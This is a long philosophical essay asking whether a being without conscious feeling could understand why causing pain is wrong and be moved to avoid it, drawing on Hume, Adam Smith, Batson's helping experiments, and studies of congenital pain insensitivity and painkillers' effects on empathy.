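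Semler's most extreme case is the octopus. We can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but we understand that its suffering is bad and why it might be wrong to harm it. So Semler thinks our consciousness isn't what gives us this understanding. She also quotes the philosopher Dror, who argues that what matters morally is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like.

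These are good objections to the view that we have to share an experience to understand its moral importance. Véliz doesn't hold that view, as her remarks about childbirth show. Semler herself raises the problem that everyone in her examples has felt something. The person thinking about refugees has been frightened and homesick. Someone who has burnt his hand may think an injured octopus is feeling something similar but stranger. People who have seen most shades of blue can probably imagine one they have missed, but Mary, in her black-and-white room, can't imagine any.

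So perhaps the big difference is between having felt something bad and having felt nothing at all. Semler asks anyone who believes this to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt any, and why a little first-hand experience of something bad should help us understand morality more broadly.

On the first question, the story about seat 7 suggests that someone who knows only *that* people hate pain doesn't know what there is to hate about it. An answer to the second might be that anyone who has minded one thing knows what it is to mind. This could help him understand cases as different as toothache and exile. The answer is reasonable, though Mel's friend might say she doesn't need this kind of help.

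### Where the burden of proof lies

Semler admits that her nonconscious moral agent is partly speculative. She claims only that her argument shifts the burden of proof to people who think a moral agent needs some minimum of felt experience.

I think she is right about Véliz's general claim. A claim about every possible being needs a strong argument. Mary and Owen's first migraine provide part of one, because they make it plausible that a being without feelings would miss something about why pain is bad. Véliz would still have to show that nobody who missed it could understand enough to be responsible. We don't usually require much understanding for that. If a healthy twenty-year-old leaves an old woman standing on the bus, we hold him responsible, although he may have little idea what arthritis is like. He has been tired and sore, but it isn't obvious that our judgement of him depends on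 it.

Imagining zombies doesn't help much, because each side can describe the zombie to suit its own view. Semler's zombie has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and may offer to compensate the victim. She asks why we shouldn't hold it responsible. Véliz considers a creature that behaves the same way and finds it incoherent to call it a moral agent. Anyone who doubts that a being without feelings can understand wrongness will also doubt that Semler's zombie is explaining anything, however sensible it sounds.

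The burden of proof is different when the claim is about an actual being. If a company says that its robot understands why it mustn't hurt people, the company has to give us some reason to believe it. The failure of Véliz's argument wouldn't be such a reason. Neither would a record of good behaviour in familiar situations, because a robot could behave well without understanding why, just as the deaf man with the tuner may stay in tune without hearing the notes.

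### What people born without pain understand

Researchers can't study Semler's imagined agent in a laboratory, but they can study people with congenital insensitivity to pain, like Brand's patient Tanya. If understanding other people's pain depends on having felt bodily pain, these people should be bad at it.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). According to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the study included twelve patients and a large comparison group. The patients showed no discomfort and didn't grimace or pull away when the researchers gave them prolonged pinpricks, pinched them, pressed hard on their bodies, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius to their limbs and faces.

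In one task, participants read about painful situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated how painful each would be from 1 to 10. The patients' ratings of other people's pain didn't differ from the comparison group's. In another task, participants judged pain from facial expressions, and the two groups' judgments were again very similar.

The third task used video clips of accidents from the website Stupidvideos.com. A skateboarder fell on his back, a gymnast dropped from the horizontal bar, and a boxer badly hurt his ankle. The participants couldn't see the victims' faces or hear them cry out. The patients gave significantly lower ratings than the comparison group, and their ratings varied more. They also had weaker aversive emotional responses to the clips.

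The patients did as well as everyone else when they had a description or a face to go on, but gave lower ratings when they had only the accident. One explanation is that people who feel pain judge a twisted ankle partly by remembering their own. Someone who has never felt pain can learn from years of conversation that dentists' drills hurt, but people talk less about falling off a horizontal bar. If that is right, the patients may have lacked only information, which better teaching could supply. We also can't tell whether their lower ratings were less accurate than other people's, because nobody asked the injured people, such as the gymnast, how much pain they felt.

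Owen's neighbour told him the drilling hurt, so Owen had the kind of evidence the patients used well. He might be worse at judging the pain if his neighbour slipped on the stairs and walked off without a word.

The study also measured emotional empathy, with a questionnaire about how readily people share others' feelings. The two groups had similar scores, but among the patients, and not in the comparison group, those with higher scores also tended to see more pain in faces and in the accidents. Danziger and colleagues conclude that a person doesn't need normal experience of pain to perceive other people's pain and feel empathy for it. They contrast this with Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, whose hero is born unable to feel pain and grows up to be a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. They also warn that people without normal experience of pain may greatly underestimate others' pain when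 emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathic enough to make up for it.

These results give some support to both sides. The patients' good results with descriptions and faces fit Semler's view that there are several ways to learn about pain. But the patients who saw the most pain in others also said they shared other people's feelings most readily, which Owen couldn't do if he had no affect at all. Because the study had only twelve patients and found a correlation, we can't tell whether empathy improved their judgements or whether, say, the more empathic patients had spent more time listening to people describe their injuries.

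In a second study, from 2009, Danziger's team scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen healthy controls while they watched body parts being injured and faces showing pain (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). The images included a finger caught in shears, according to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*. Two regions that researchers associate with pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups, though Danziger had expected a huge difference between them.

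Many researchers had taken activity in these regions to mean that we simulate another person's pain with our own pain system. That can't be quite right if these regions are also active in people who have never felt pain. Danziger's team suggested that the regions may instead process the unpleasant emotional significance of what someone sees. The same regions are also involved in grief and social exclusion.

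The groups did differ in other ways. The controls showed more bodily arousal when these two regions were more active, but the patients didn't. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in certain regions along the midline of the brain, which help us take other people's perspectives. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy, identifies these as parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex. Danziger told Science News that for people without pain, empathy is "far from automatic". His team couldn't measure the amygdala, which is important for emotion, because nearby bone interfered with the scans, so it could have missed a difference there.

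Later work gives us more reason to be careful with these scans. According to Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, researchers now dispute whether feeling pain and seeing it involve the same brain activity at all. The overlap may reflect general arousal or unpleasant feeling, or separate groups of neurons in the same region. In one earlier study, a pattern of brain activity that predicted how much pain people felt didn't predict how much pain they attributed to others. Li and colleagues also report that about three-quarters of people say they feel no pain when they see someone else hurt. So an active insula doesn't show that a patient shared the victim's pain, and most people with ordinary nerves don't seem to share it either.

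Neither study tested whether the patients understood why it is wrong to hurt people, or how they treated people in pain. Rating the pain of a stranger's fall from 1 to 10 is at most a small part of moral understanding, and a cruel person might also do it very well.

A more basic reason these studies can't settle the dispute between Véliz and Semler is that the patients can still grieve and feel left out. Danziger suggests that they may understand physical pain by relating it to emotional pain they have felt. If so, they have the minimum experience Véliz asks for. The results are strong evidence against the idea that only people who have felt bodily pain can recognise it in others. But Semler's agent has never minded anything, so if it saw a boxer twist his ankle, it would have no grief of its own to compare with his pain.

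## Sharing another's pain and being concerned for them

Danziger's patients could recognise pain that they had never felt themselves. But a man can know that his neighbour has a headache and keep using a noisy drill. An old and popular explanation is that most of us stop because we feel some of the pain too. Others think we stop because we are concerned for the person, and that sharing the pain contributes little.

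### Hume's and Smith's accounts of sympathy

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume described how one person comes to feel what another feels. We never perceive the other person's feeling directly, but form an idea of it from signs such as a pale face or a groan. Hume thought that an idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in being fainter, so anything that makes the idea lively enough will turn it into the feeling. He thought our awareness of ourselves does this because it is always vivid and lends some of its vividness to our ideas of people who resemble us, live near us or belong to our family. Hume remarked that watching assistants lay out bandages and heat irons for a serious operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began.

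Sharing another's pain doesn't always lead to kindness. Hume noticed that people who watched a criminal go to the scaffold often felt tenderly towards him, and even thought him unusually handsome. People who saw a man on the rack felt no such tenderness, because horror took up all their attention.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role than Hume had. He argued that we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation and feel something like what we would feel there. When we see a stick about to hit someone's leg, for example, we pull back our own. Smith concluded that sympathy comes less from seeing someone's feeling than from considering the situation that causes it.

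In Smith's account, we can sympathise with someone who doesn't have the feeling at all. His example is a man who has lost his reason and who laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. The onlooker is anguished because she imagines being in that condition while still being able to judge it, which is impossible. Smith says we even sympathise with the dead. We think how miserable it must be to lose the sunlight and lie in a cold grave, although none of this can trouble them. He called this an illusion of the imagination, but a useful one, because it makes us dread death, and that dread restrains us from injustice.

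Hume knew of similar cases, such as a captive infant prince, whom we pity all the more because he has no idea of his misfortune. Hume thought this happens because we have learned which feeling usually goes with such a misfortune, and our imagination supplies it even when the victim doesn't feel it.

The man whose diaries Tom read aloud doesn't feel his misfortune either. Someone who could only catch other people's feelings would catch his good mood. Someone who knows about the party and imagines being him may feel mortified. It would be odd to say that she is sharing his mortification, since he feels none and hers comes from understanding his situation.

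### Batson's experiments on escape

Putting down the drill relieved both Ruth and her neighbour. In 1981 Batson and four colleagues published an experiment that separated concern from distress by giving some people a way to leave.

Forty-four female psychology students each watched a recording of an actress playing Elaine, another student who was receiving electric shocks as she worked. They believed that Elaine was real and the broadcast was live. Elaine was visibly struggling and explained that a horse had once thrown her onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

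Half of the women knew that they would have to watch only the first two of Elaine's ten rounds. The others knew that if they refused to swap, they would have to watch all ten. The researchers also showed each woman a questionnaire in Elaine's name, with answers that were either very like her own or very unlike them. They expected likeness to increase concern, much as Hume would have done. This is how many women offered to take the shocks:

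| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the watcher | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the watcher | 91% | 82% |

If the women had wanted only to stop feeling upset, we would expect them to have left whenever leaving was easy. Most of those who thought Elaine was unlike them did leave. Nearly all of those who thought Elaine was like them offered to take the shocks, even when they could have walked out. However, each group had only eleven women, so the 18% is two people.

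A second experiment varied the feelings in a different way, by giving the women a placebo. Some heard that it would make them uneasy, which led them to attribute their distress to the pill and see what was left as concern. Others heard that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, which led them to attribute their concern to the pill and see what was left as distress. When it was easy to leave, 83% of the women who thought they mainly felt concern offered to help, against 33% of those who thought they mainly felt distress.

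A woman who can leave the room may still expect to lie awake thinking about Elaine, and may take the shocks to avoid a bad night. Batson spent years testing explanations of this kind, for example by giving people a good excuse not to help, and found that those who felt concern still tended to help. The Elaine experiment also doesn't show everything the helpers felt, only what they were aiming at. Someone very concerned about Elaine may have shared her fear of the next shock, and that shared fear may have produced the concern.

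In 1997, Batson and his colleagues compared two ways of imagining another person's trouble. People who imagined how a bereaved student felt reported mostly concern. People who imagined how they themselves would feel in her place also reported concern, but much more distress. Smith usually describes the second exercise. But late in his book he says that when he condoles with a man who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really that man, not what he himself would suffer if he had a son and lost him. If Batson's results hold generally, the difference between the two exercises matters in practice, because distress makes us want to get away.

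### The rival explanation: oneness

In 1997, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues offered a different explanation of Batson's results. They asked students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and to imagine this person in some trouble, such as losing a home. The students said how much they would do to help and how concerned they felt. They also picked the pair of overlapping circles that best showed how close they were to the person. Students who felt more concern tended to say they would help more. But once Cialdini's team allowed for closeness, concern no longer predicted any substantial help. The team suggested that we help people when we see part of ourselves in them, so our help isn't strictly selfless.

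Batson's group replied in the same year with experiments about Katie, a student raising her younger brother and sister after their parents had died. Some participants thought Katie went to their own university, and others thought she went to a rival one. Concern for Katie increased offers of help about equally in both groups, and the researchers found no sign that concerned participants were confusing themselves with her. In addition, Cialdini's students had only imagined what they would do, and people may well think they ought to say they would do more for a sister than for a stranger.

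The idea of oneness is also hard to take literally. Someone who couldn't tell her neighbour's migraine from her own would take medicine herself instead of giving it to her neighbour. If "oneness" only means that her neighbour's welfare matters to her almost as much as her own, it is close to what most people mean by concern. We can feel at one with a sister without feeling her toothache, so neither side in this dispute explains helping by shared pain.

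### Dulling people's own pain

These experiments changed what people knew or paid attention to. More recent studies try to change how much pain people feel. If we use our own capacity for pain to respond to other people's pain, a painkiller might make us less kind.

*Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) describes an experiment in which Dominik Mischkowski and two colleagues at Ohio State University gave students either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo. The students met one another and then listened to short blasts of white noise, some as loud as 105 decibels. Those who had taken paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant and thought that another student would too. They also reported less distress and less concern for that student, and they reacted less strongly when they watched two players shut a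 third out of an online ball game.

In Ohio State University's *When you take acetaminophen, you don't feel others' pain as much* (2016), students who took the drug shared less of others' pain and also felt somewhat less concern for them. The title mentions only the pain, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also gave no one a chance to help.

It isn't clear that the drug worked by dulling pain, either. A statistical analysis suggested that students cared less about another person hearing the noise because it bothered them less themselves, but it didn't account for why they cared less about the player left out of the game. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) later reported that the 114 students had also read about people with good news, such as a man whose girlfriend accepted his proposal. The paracetamol group took less pleasure in the news than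 the placebo group, although both groups gave similar estimates of how happy the people in the stories were. So the drug may dull our feelings about other people in general. About 62% of the students guessed correctly which liquid they had drunk, though the results didn't depend on their guesses.

Tully and Petrinovic point out that these students were healthy and had no pain to relieve. People in pain tend to have less attention to spare for others, and a study of nursing-home residents found that paracetamol made them more sociable. Someone with toothache may well treat others better after taking a painkiller.

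In 2015, Markus Rütgen and his colleagues in Vienna gave people a pill with no active ingredient and convinced them that it was a powerful painkiller. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) recount in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* that the pill reduced people's own pain from electric shocks, their ratings of another person's pain, and how unpleasant they found it to watch. Brain regions that respond both to our own pain and to other people's showed matching changes. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, largely removed the effects. Rütgen's team concluded that empathy for pain is grounded in our own pain.

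This is better evidence than a scan alone because the researchers changed one thing and saw another change with it. But they may have changed more than pain, since Zaki, Wager and colleagues (2016) note in *The Anatomy of Suffering* that fake painkillers also affect stress and anxiety. People who think they have taken a strong painkiller may just be calmer, and that may make them less upset by someone else's shock. The effect also seems to require a treatment meant for the whole body. The Vienna group found no corresponding loss of empathy when it put a fake painkilling gel on one part of the body.

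### Do people with less pain help less?

The Vienna group then tested helping directly. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave the fake painkiller to 45 people and compared them with 45 who took nothing. Each participant made 75 choices about a stranger they believed was about to receive six very painful shocks. Participants could spare the stranger between one and five of the shocks by squeezing a handgrip at 30% to 70% of their full strength. The stranger was working with the researchers and received no shocks during this task.

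The people who had taken the pill helped less often when a squeeze would spare the stranger only one shock, but the groups didn't differ when it would spare him two or more. When they did help, the pill group also squeezed slightly less hard, averaging 0.43 on the researchers' measure of force compared with 0.44 in the other group. They tried just as hard as the others to win money for themselves, although the researchers tested this only once.

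Hartmann and colleagues had expected the pill to reduce empathy as well. It reduced the participants' own pain, but the two groups gave similar ratings of how much pain the stranger was in and how unpleasant it was to watch. The differences went in the expected direction but were far smaller than in the laboratory's earlier work. So comparing the groups gives no reason to think the pill made people less helpful by making them share less pain.

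Across all 90 participants in Hartmann and colleagues' study, those who found the stranger's shocks more unpleasant to watch also helped more often, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Helping was not related to how painful they thought the shocks were for the stranger, or to how painful they found their own. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who felt less pain helped less because they found other people's pain less unpleasant, but the estimated effect was tiny. Part of it could come from some people choosing low numbers on every scale, whether they are rating their own pain or someone else's.

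Even if the link is real, finding another person's shock unpleasant isn't the same as sharing his pain. A participant might rate the shock as very unpleasant because her own hand tingled, because she couldn't bear to look, or because she felt sorry for him. A single rating doesn't distinguish between these reactions, though Batson's work suggests that they can lead to very different behaviour.

The pill mattered only when one shock was at stake. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that when people can prevent a lot of pain, they feel a strong moral urge to do it without question, whereas a small benefit leaves more room for doubt. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, feelings influenced the participants most when they were least sure that they ought to help.

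### Later studies, from 2023 to 2026

Work since then hasn't settled the matter. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023), in *A pill as a quick solution*, surveyed 940 people, mostly young women, about their use of painkillers. Those who took them more often didn't report less empathy or less willingness to help. Those who took a pill at the first sign of pain did report slightly less concern for others and slightly less helpfulness, but just as much distress and vicarious pain as everyone else. These results hint that helpfulness goes with concern rather than with shared pain, but the correlations were very weak and the data were self-reported.

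Chen, Putkinen and colleagues (2024), in *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain*, gave 30 Finnish women six euros in each round of an experiment. A woman first saw a video of someone receiving a shock. She could then pay to make the next one milder, at one euro for each point on a ten-point pain scale. On average, the women paid about 88 cents more for each extra point of pain they had seen, though they would have kept only a tenth of that money if they hadn't spent it. They might have matched their help so closely to what they saw by feeling more when the victim looked worse, or just by reading her face accurately. The study also related the women's brain responses to their opioid receptors, but only 14 had the necessary scan, and a correlation in such a small group can't show that shared pain caused anyone to pay.

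Braunstein and colleagues tried to remove people's expectations about painkillers. Their 35 volunteers took naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and believed both pills were meant to improve a brain scan. Naltrexone blocks the body's own pain relief, so the researchers predicted it would increase both the volunteers' pain and their empathy. With naltrexone, the volunteers instead rated their own shocks as less painful and found another person's shocks less unpleasant to watch. The drug didn't significantly change their ratings of how much pain the other person was in, or how long they could keep a hand in cold water. A technical fault made the brain scans unusable.

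The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that the volunteers' own pain and their discomfort at other people's pain moved in the same direction. This fits the idea of a shared mechanism, but the theory predicted the opposite result, so the finding supports it less. Braunstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments with fake painkillers and naltrexone all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been replicated elsewhere.

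Together, these studies make it plausible that our own pain system has some influence on how much other people's pain bothers us. They provide much less evidence that it influences how much we help. The one experiment that tested how dulled pain affects helping found an effect in the cases where help did the least good.

### Bloom's and Prinz's case against empathy

Even if further research shows that shared pain makes people more helpful, the psychologist Paul Bloom would still advise us not to rely on it. In *Against Empathy* (2016), a book with the same title as Prinz's paper, he compares empathy to a spotlight that shows us one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. We tend to point it at people who are close to us, attractive or like us. We also can't feel eight times as much pain for eight children in hospital as we do for one. In a study that Bloom discusses, people gave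 more to save a single child with a name and a photograph than to save a group of eight.

Prinz lists similar faults in empathy. In mock trials, jurors recommended lighter sentences when the defendant looked sad and harsher ones when the victim did. Students felt more for puppies and small children than for other students. People donate after a dramatic flood but rarely for a disease that kills far more people. Prinz also thinks that empathy doesn't motivate us much when helping requires a significant sacrifice, and that anger and guilt motivate us more. A man may feel a pang for distant factory workers and still buy the shirts they make, but if he is angry at the factory's owners, he may join a boycott.

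Adam Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses sorrow and sleeps soundly that night, though he wouldn't sleep at all if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet Smith says he would never sacrifice all those people to save the finger. Since his feelings for them are so weak, Smith argues that something else must hold him back, and he names reason, principle and conscience. The example doesn't show whether these could move a man who had no feelings at all.

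In the experiment that critics of empathy cite most often, Batson's group asked students in 1995 to listen to an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on the waiting list of a charity that made such children more comfortable. The students could move her to the top, but this would put her ahead of children who were sicker or had waited longer, and whose interviews they hadn't heard. Among students who had tried to stay objective while listening, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those who had tried to imagine how she felt.

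But this is a problem for Bloom as well. Batson usually produces concern by having people imagine how another person feels, and the students who moved Sheri up reported more concern. They may not have shared her pain. They were unfair because they cared about one child more than the rest, which anyone can do without feeling that child's pain. Bloom recommends replacing empathy with compassion guided by reason. Since people can also feel more compassion for one person than for others, reason would have to prevent much of this unfairness.

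### Training empathy and training compassion

Bloom relies partly on the neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki, whose *Empathy and compassion* (2014) distinguishes feeling *with* someone from feeling *for* them. Much of their case is based on an experiment in which a group of women first practised sharing other people's suffering. The women then practised compassion by calling up warm wishes for someone they loved and gradually extending them to strangers. At each stage, they watched short films of people in distress.

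After the empathy training, the films made participants feel worse, and brain regions associated with seeing others in pain became more active. After the compassion training, their bad feelings decreased again and they reported more good ones. Different regions, which researchers associate with reward and affection, became more active. A comparison group that had practised memorising things did not show this pattern.

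So people can learn to face suffering without feeling so much of it, and without becoming indifferent to it. All the women did the empathy training first, though, so some of the improvement might have come from getting used to the films or from relief at a more pleasant exercise. The experiment also measured feelings and brain activity, not whether the women helped anyone. In an earlier study by the same group, people who spent a day learning compassion helped strangers more in a computer game than people who spent a day learning a memory technique. That study had no group trained in empathy, so it doesn't show which training makes people more helpful.

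The women still felt warm towards the people in the films, which Owen can't do if he has no affect. The training is good evidence that concern needn't hurt as much as shared pain does, but not that we can do without feelings.

### The defence of empathy

Defenders of empathy usually admit that it is biased, but reply that we can correct it. Hume made this reply. He agreed that we sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and more with countrymen than with foreigners. But he observed that we praise the same virtues in China as in England, because we have learned to allow for our position, much as we know that a distant house isn't really tiny. Smith proposed a similar correction, in which we try to judge our conduct as an imaginary impartial spectator would.

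People can also extend their empathy on purpose, even to a murderer, so it isn't hopelessly prejudiced. In another set of experiments, Batson and his colleagues asked students to imagine the feelings of a person with AIDS, a homeless man or a convicted murderer. The students who did came to think better of the whole group that the person belonged to. In the murderer's case, most of the change appeared only when a researcher telephoned them a week or two later.

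The alternatives to empathy are biased too. People get angrier about insults to their own country than to someone else's, and a jury can be too angry as easily as too sympathetic. If bias were enough to disqualify a motive, we would have to reject the anger Prinz favours along with empathy.

Defenders of shared pain can add that somebody has to notice suffering before concern or principle can lead anyone to help, and a wince makes us notice quickly because it interrupts whatever we were doing. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* describes how shared pain can lead either to concern for the other person or to distress that gets in the way of helping. On this view, the critics have described the cases where it ends in distress, while the women at Elaine's broadcast who stayed to help may be examples of it leading to concern.

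These are fair points, but the first supports much of the critics' case. To correct her sympathy, someone has to know whether it is too strong or too weak. If a woman feels little about a distant famine but gives because she sees that the people there matter as much as her neighbours, she isn't using shared pain to decide how much to give. The point about noticing is stronger, but Ruth and Owen both learned about the migraine because the man told them, and nobody has shown that people who don't wince at others' pain generally fail to notice when others need help.

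For typical people, helping seems to depend more on concern than on shared pain. When leaving is easy, people who are concerned still tend to help, while people who are mainly upset tend to leave. Shared pain probably contributes in some cases, by catching our attention or by turning into concern. The painkiller studies are compatible with a modest contribution of that kind, but they don't show that shared pain is necessary. If Ruth stopped wincing but still cared how her neighbour was, we would have no good reason to expect her to start drilling again.

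## Whether a principle can move someone without a feeling

Ruth could stop wincing and still put down her drill, because she would still be concerned for the man next door. But concern, as Batson defines it, is an emotion. Suppose Owen has no emotions. He knows that his drill is hurting the man, and he believes he ought to stop, but he also wants to finish putting up his shelves. Many philosophers have thought that a belief alone couldn't make him stop.

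### Hume's argument

Hume gave the classic argument for this view in his *Treatise*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls it the "Influence Argument". It runs roughly like this:

1. Reason alone can't move anyone to act.
2. Moral judgements can move people to act.
3. So moral judgements don't come from reason alone.

Hume defends the first premise by considering two kinds of reasoning. One is about how ideas are related, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes because he has debts to settle, but the total doesn't make him pay. The other is about causes and effects, and Owen can use it to work out that his drill is giving someone a headache. But in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume points out that such a connection can't concern us if we don't care about either the cause or the effect. If Owen doesn't care about headaches, learning that he is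 causing one won't move him to stop.

Hume also argues that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, doesn't represent anything. Owen's belief that the wall is brick is either true or false, but anger, Hume says, is more like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so reasoning can't show it to be false. Reasoning can correct only a belief that comes with a passion, as when someone longs for a fruit until he learns that it tastes foul. This led Hume to say that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He meant that whatever is wrong with that preference, it isn't an error of reasoning.

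Hume argues that if reason can't move us to act, it can't stop us from acting either. Someone who resists temptation must have another passion opposing it. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

The second premise rests on common experience. Hume observes in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that people do some things because they think they are obliged to and avoid others because they think them unjust. If morality had no such influence, nobody would bother to teach it.

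The second premise is also open to question, although Hume thought that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to deny the first. Moral judgements might move us only when combined with a desire. An engineer's judgement that a bridge is unsafe keeps people off it because they don't want to fall, and nobody concludes that engineering is based on feeling. In the same way, reason alone might tell Owen that drilling is wrong, and he might stop because he also wants to avoid doing wrong. If so, Hume's argument doesn't show where moral judgements come from, although Owen still needs a desire as well as a belief in order to act.

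### Passions we hardly feel

Hume didn't think that every passion makes itself felt, which may leave room for being kind on principle. He describes "calm" desires that cause so little emotion that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Some are instincts, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children. Others are a general desire for what is good and an aversion to what is bad. Since reasoning is calm too, people easily mistake these desires for reason.

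A calm passion can be strong. For Hume, strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones. A father who gets up for the fourth time in a night to a crying baby may feel mostly annoyance and nothing he would call tenderness. Hume would say that he still got up out of kindness to children, which is a calm passion.

If a kind person says that she helps on principle and feels little, Hume needn't think she is lying. He can say that she has a calm desire for other people's good and mistakes it for a conclusion of reason. But he can say the same of anyone who seems to act on reason alone, by supposing a passion too calm to notice, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against him.

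Owen is a harder case for Hume than she is, because even a passion with little emotion has some, and Hume usually traces desire back to the prospect of pleasure or pain. He makes exceptions, such as the desire for our friends' happiness, which he says later in the *Treatise* comes from a natural instinct and produces pleasure and pain instead of arising from them. So Hume didn't think we help our friends in order to feel good, but he never describes a creature that feels nothing and still wants something. Commentators disagree about much of this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate over what he meant by his main claims and how he argued for them.

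### Defining desires by what they do

Many of Hume's modern followers have dropped feeling from their account of desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, summarises a widely accepted picture in which an agent's beliefs represent how things are and how she could change them, while her desires draw her towards how things could be. He notes that this picture defines desire by its role in producing action, whatever it feels like.

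The philosopher Michael Smith defends a theory of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), theories like Smith's hold that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Suppose Owen hears his drill running. If he believed it was off, he should drop that belief, but if he wants it to be off, he keeps the desire and reaches for the switch.

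In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that desires can't simply be feelings, because we can be wrong about what we want. He describes a man who goes out of his way every morning to buy his newspaper at a stand that sells the same papers as any other but has mirrors behind the counter. The man would angrily deny that he goes there to look at himself, yet if the owner took the mirrors down, he would switch to a nearer stand. We would naturally say that he wants to see his reflection, though he has never noticed a feeling of wanting to.

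If any tendency to act counted as a desire, a woman with a stutter would want to stutter. Defining a desire as a tendency to do what one believes will bring about a certain result avoids this problem, but it still gets some cases wrong. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will lead to a double fault, and her nerves may then make her serve that way, even though she doesn't want to lose the point. Some philosophers therefore say that producing action must be the function of a desire, not just something it happens to do.

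Other philosophers think pleasure belongs in the definition of desire. On their view, to want tea is to be disposed to enjoy getting it and to dislike going without. Galen Strawson defends a theory like this, partly because he thinks only a conscious being can have a desire for anything. He also imagines creatures that can't act but are pleased or displeased by what happens, and thinks they would want the things that please them. That seems right, but it would show only that desire is possible without action, and Owen needs the reverse. A common objection to such theories is that getting what we want causes pleasure, and a cause isn't its effect. Wanting and liking can also occur separately, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention. For example, an addict may badly want a drug he no longer enjoys.

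Humeans disagree about the role of feeling. Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean theory than Smith's and gives feeling a larger role. He thinks our desires typically make it pleasant to picture getting what we want, and that this helps explain what deliberating is like. Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments didn't settle the issue in the Humeans' favour.

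If a desire is defined by its function, Owen has to want the man to be free of pain, or want to do what is right, but he needn't feel anything when he wants it. So "nobody can be kind without feelings" doesn't follow from "nobody acts without a desire", though people often overlook this. To deny that Owen can be kind, a critic has to argue either that unfelt desires are impossible or that they are the wrong kind of desire for a kind person to have.

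### Whether an unfelt desire is a way of caring

Véliz thinks that imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause helps motivate us. In her view, a creature that can't imagine this doesn't care, and it doesn't act for moral reasons, however helpful its actions are.

Semler agrees that an agent without consciousness wouldn't care in that sense, but she thinks it could still desire that other people do well, and could act on that desire. She points out that we often want things without any feeling of wanting them. Her example is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Thea doesn't feel anything in wanting the marker. She is at the whiteboard because she wants to share what she knows, and on most days she doesn't feel that desire either.

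A critic can reply that Thea's desire to teach can still give rise to feelings, since she would be disappointed if her students learned nothing. Semler's agent would never be disappointed by anything, so its desire to help would have no connection to feeling. This difference is real, but whether it matters depends on whether the possible disappointment is part of Thea's wanting to teach or only one of its usual effects, which returns us to the dispute about how to define desire.

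Semler also argues from the failure of psychological egoism, the theory that everything we do is for our own benefit. In one version, we always aim at our own pleasure. Most philosophers reject it, since people do some things for others, or because they are right, regardless of how this makes them feel. Semler infers that moral motivation could survive without feelings. But this doesn't follow. A woman who takes electric shocks in Elaine's place may be aiming only at Elaine's welfare, and may still have that aim because of an emotion, her concern for Elaine. So feelings may still move us to help even when they aren't our goal.

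An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn raises a further problem for unfelt desires. Quinn imagines a man disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio's being on. If desires are dispositions to act, he wants the radios to be on, but he hardly cares about them. Perhaps Owen relieves pain in the same way.

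A feeling wouldn't help the man with the radios, though. Suppose he gets an unpleasant itch whenever he sees a silent radio, and it stops when he turns the knob. He now feels something but still sees no point in what he is doing, so what he lacked was a reason. If Owen counts the neighbour's pain as a reason, he isn't like this man. Véliz would deny that Owen can really do this, but she would then rely on her claim about understanding, and her argument about motivation would add nothing to it.

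Owen's actions also depend on which desire he has. Suppose the man next door faints and goes quiet. If Owen only wanted the complaints to end, he would start drilling again, but if he wants the man to be all right, he will notice that the silence is odd and go round to knock, even when nobody has asked him to and his shelves are unfinished. Much of what we ordinarily mean by caring about someone consists of noticing and persisting in this way, neither of which is a sensation.

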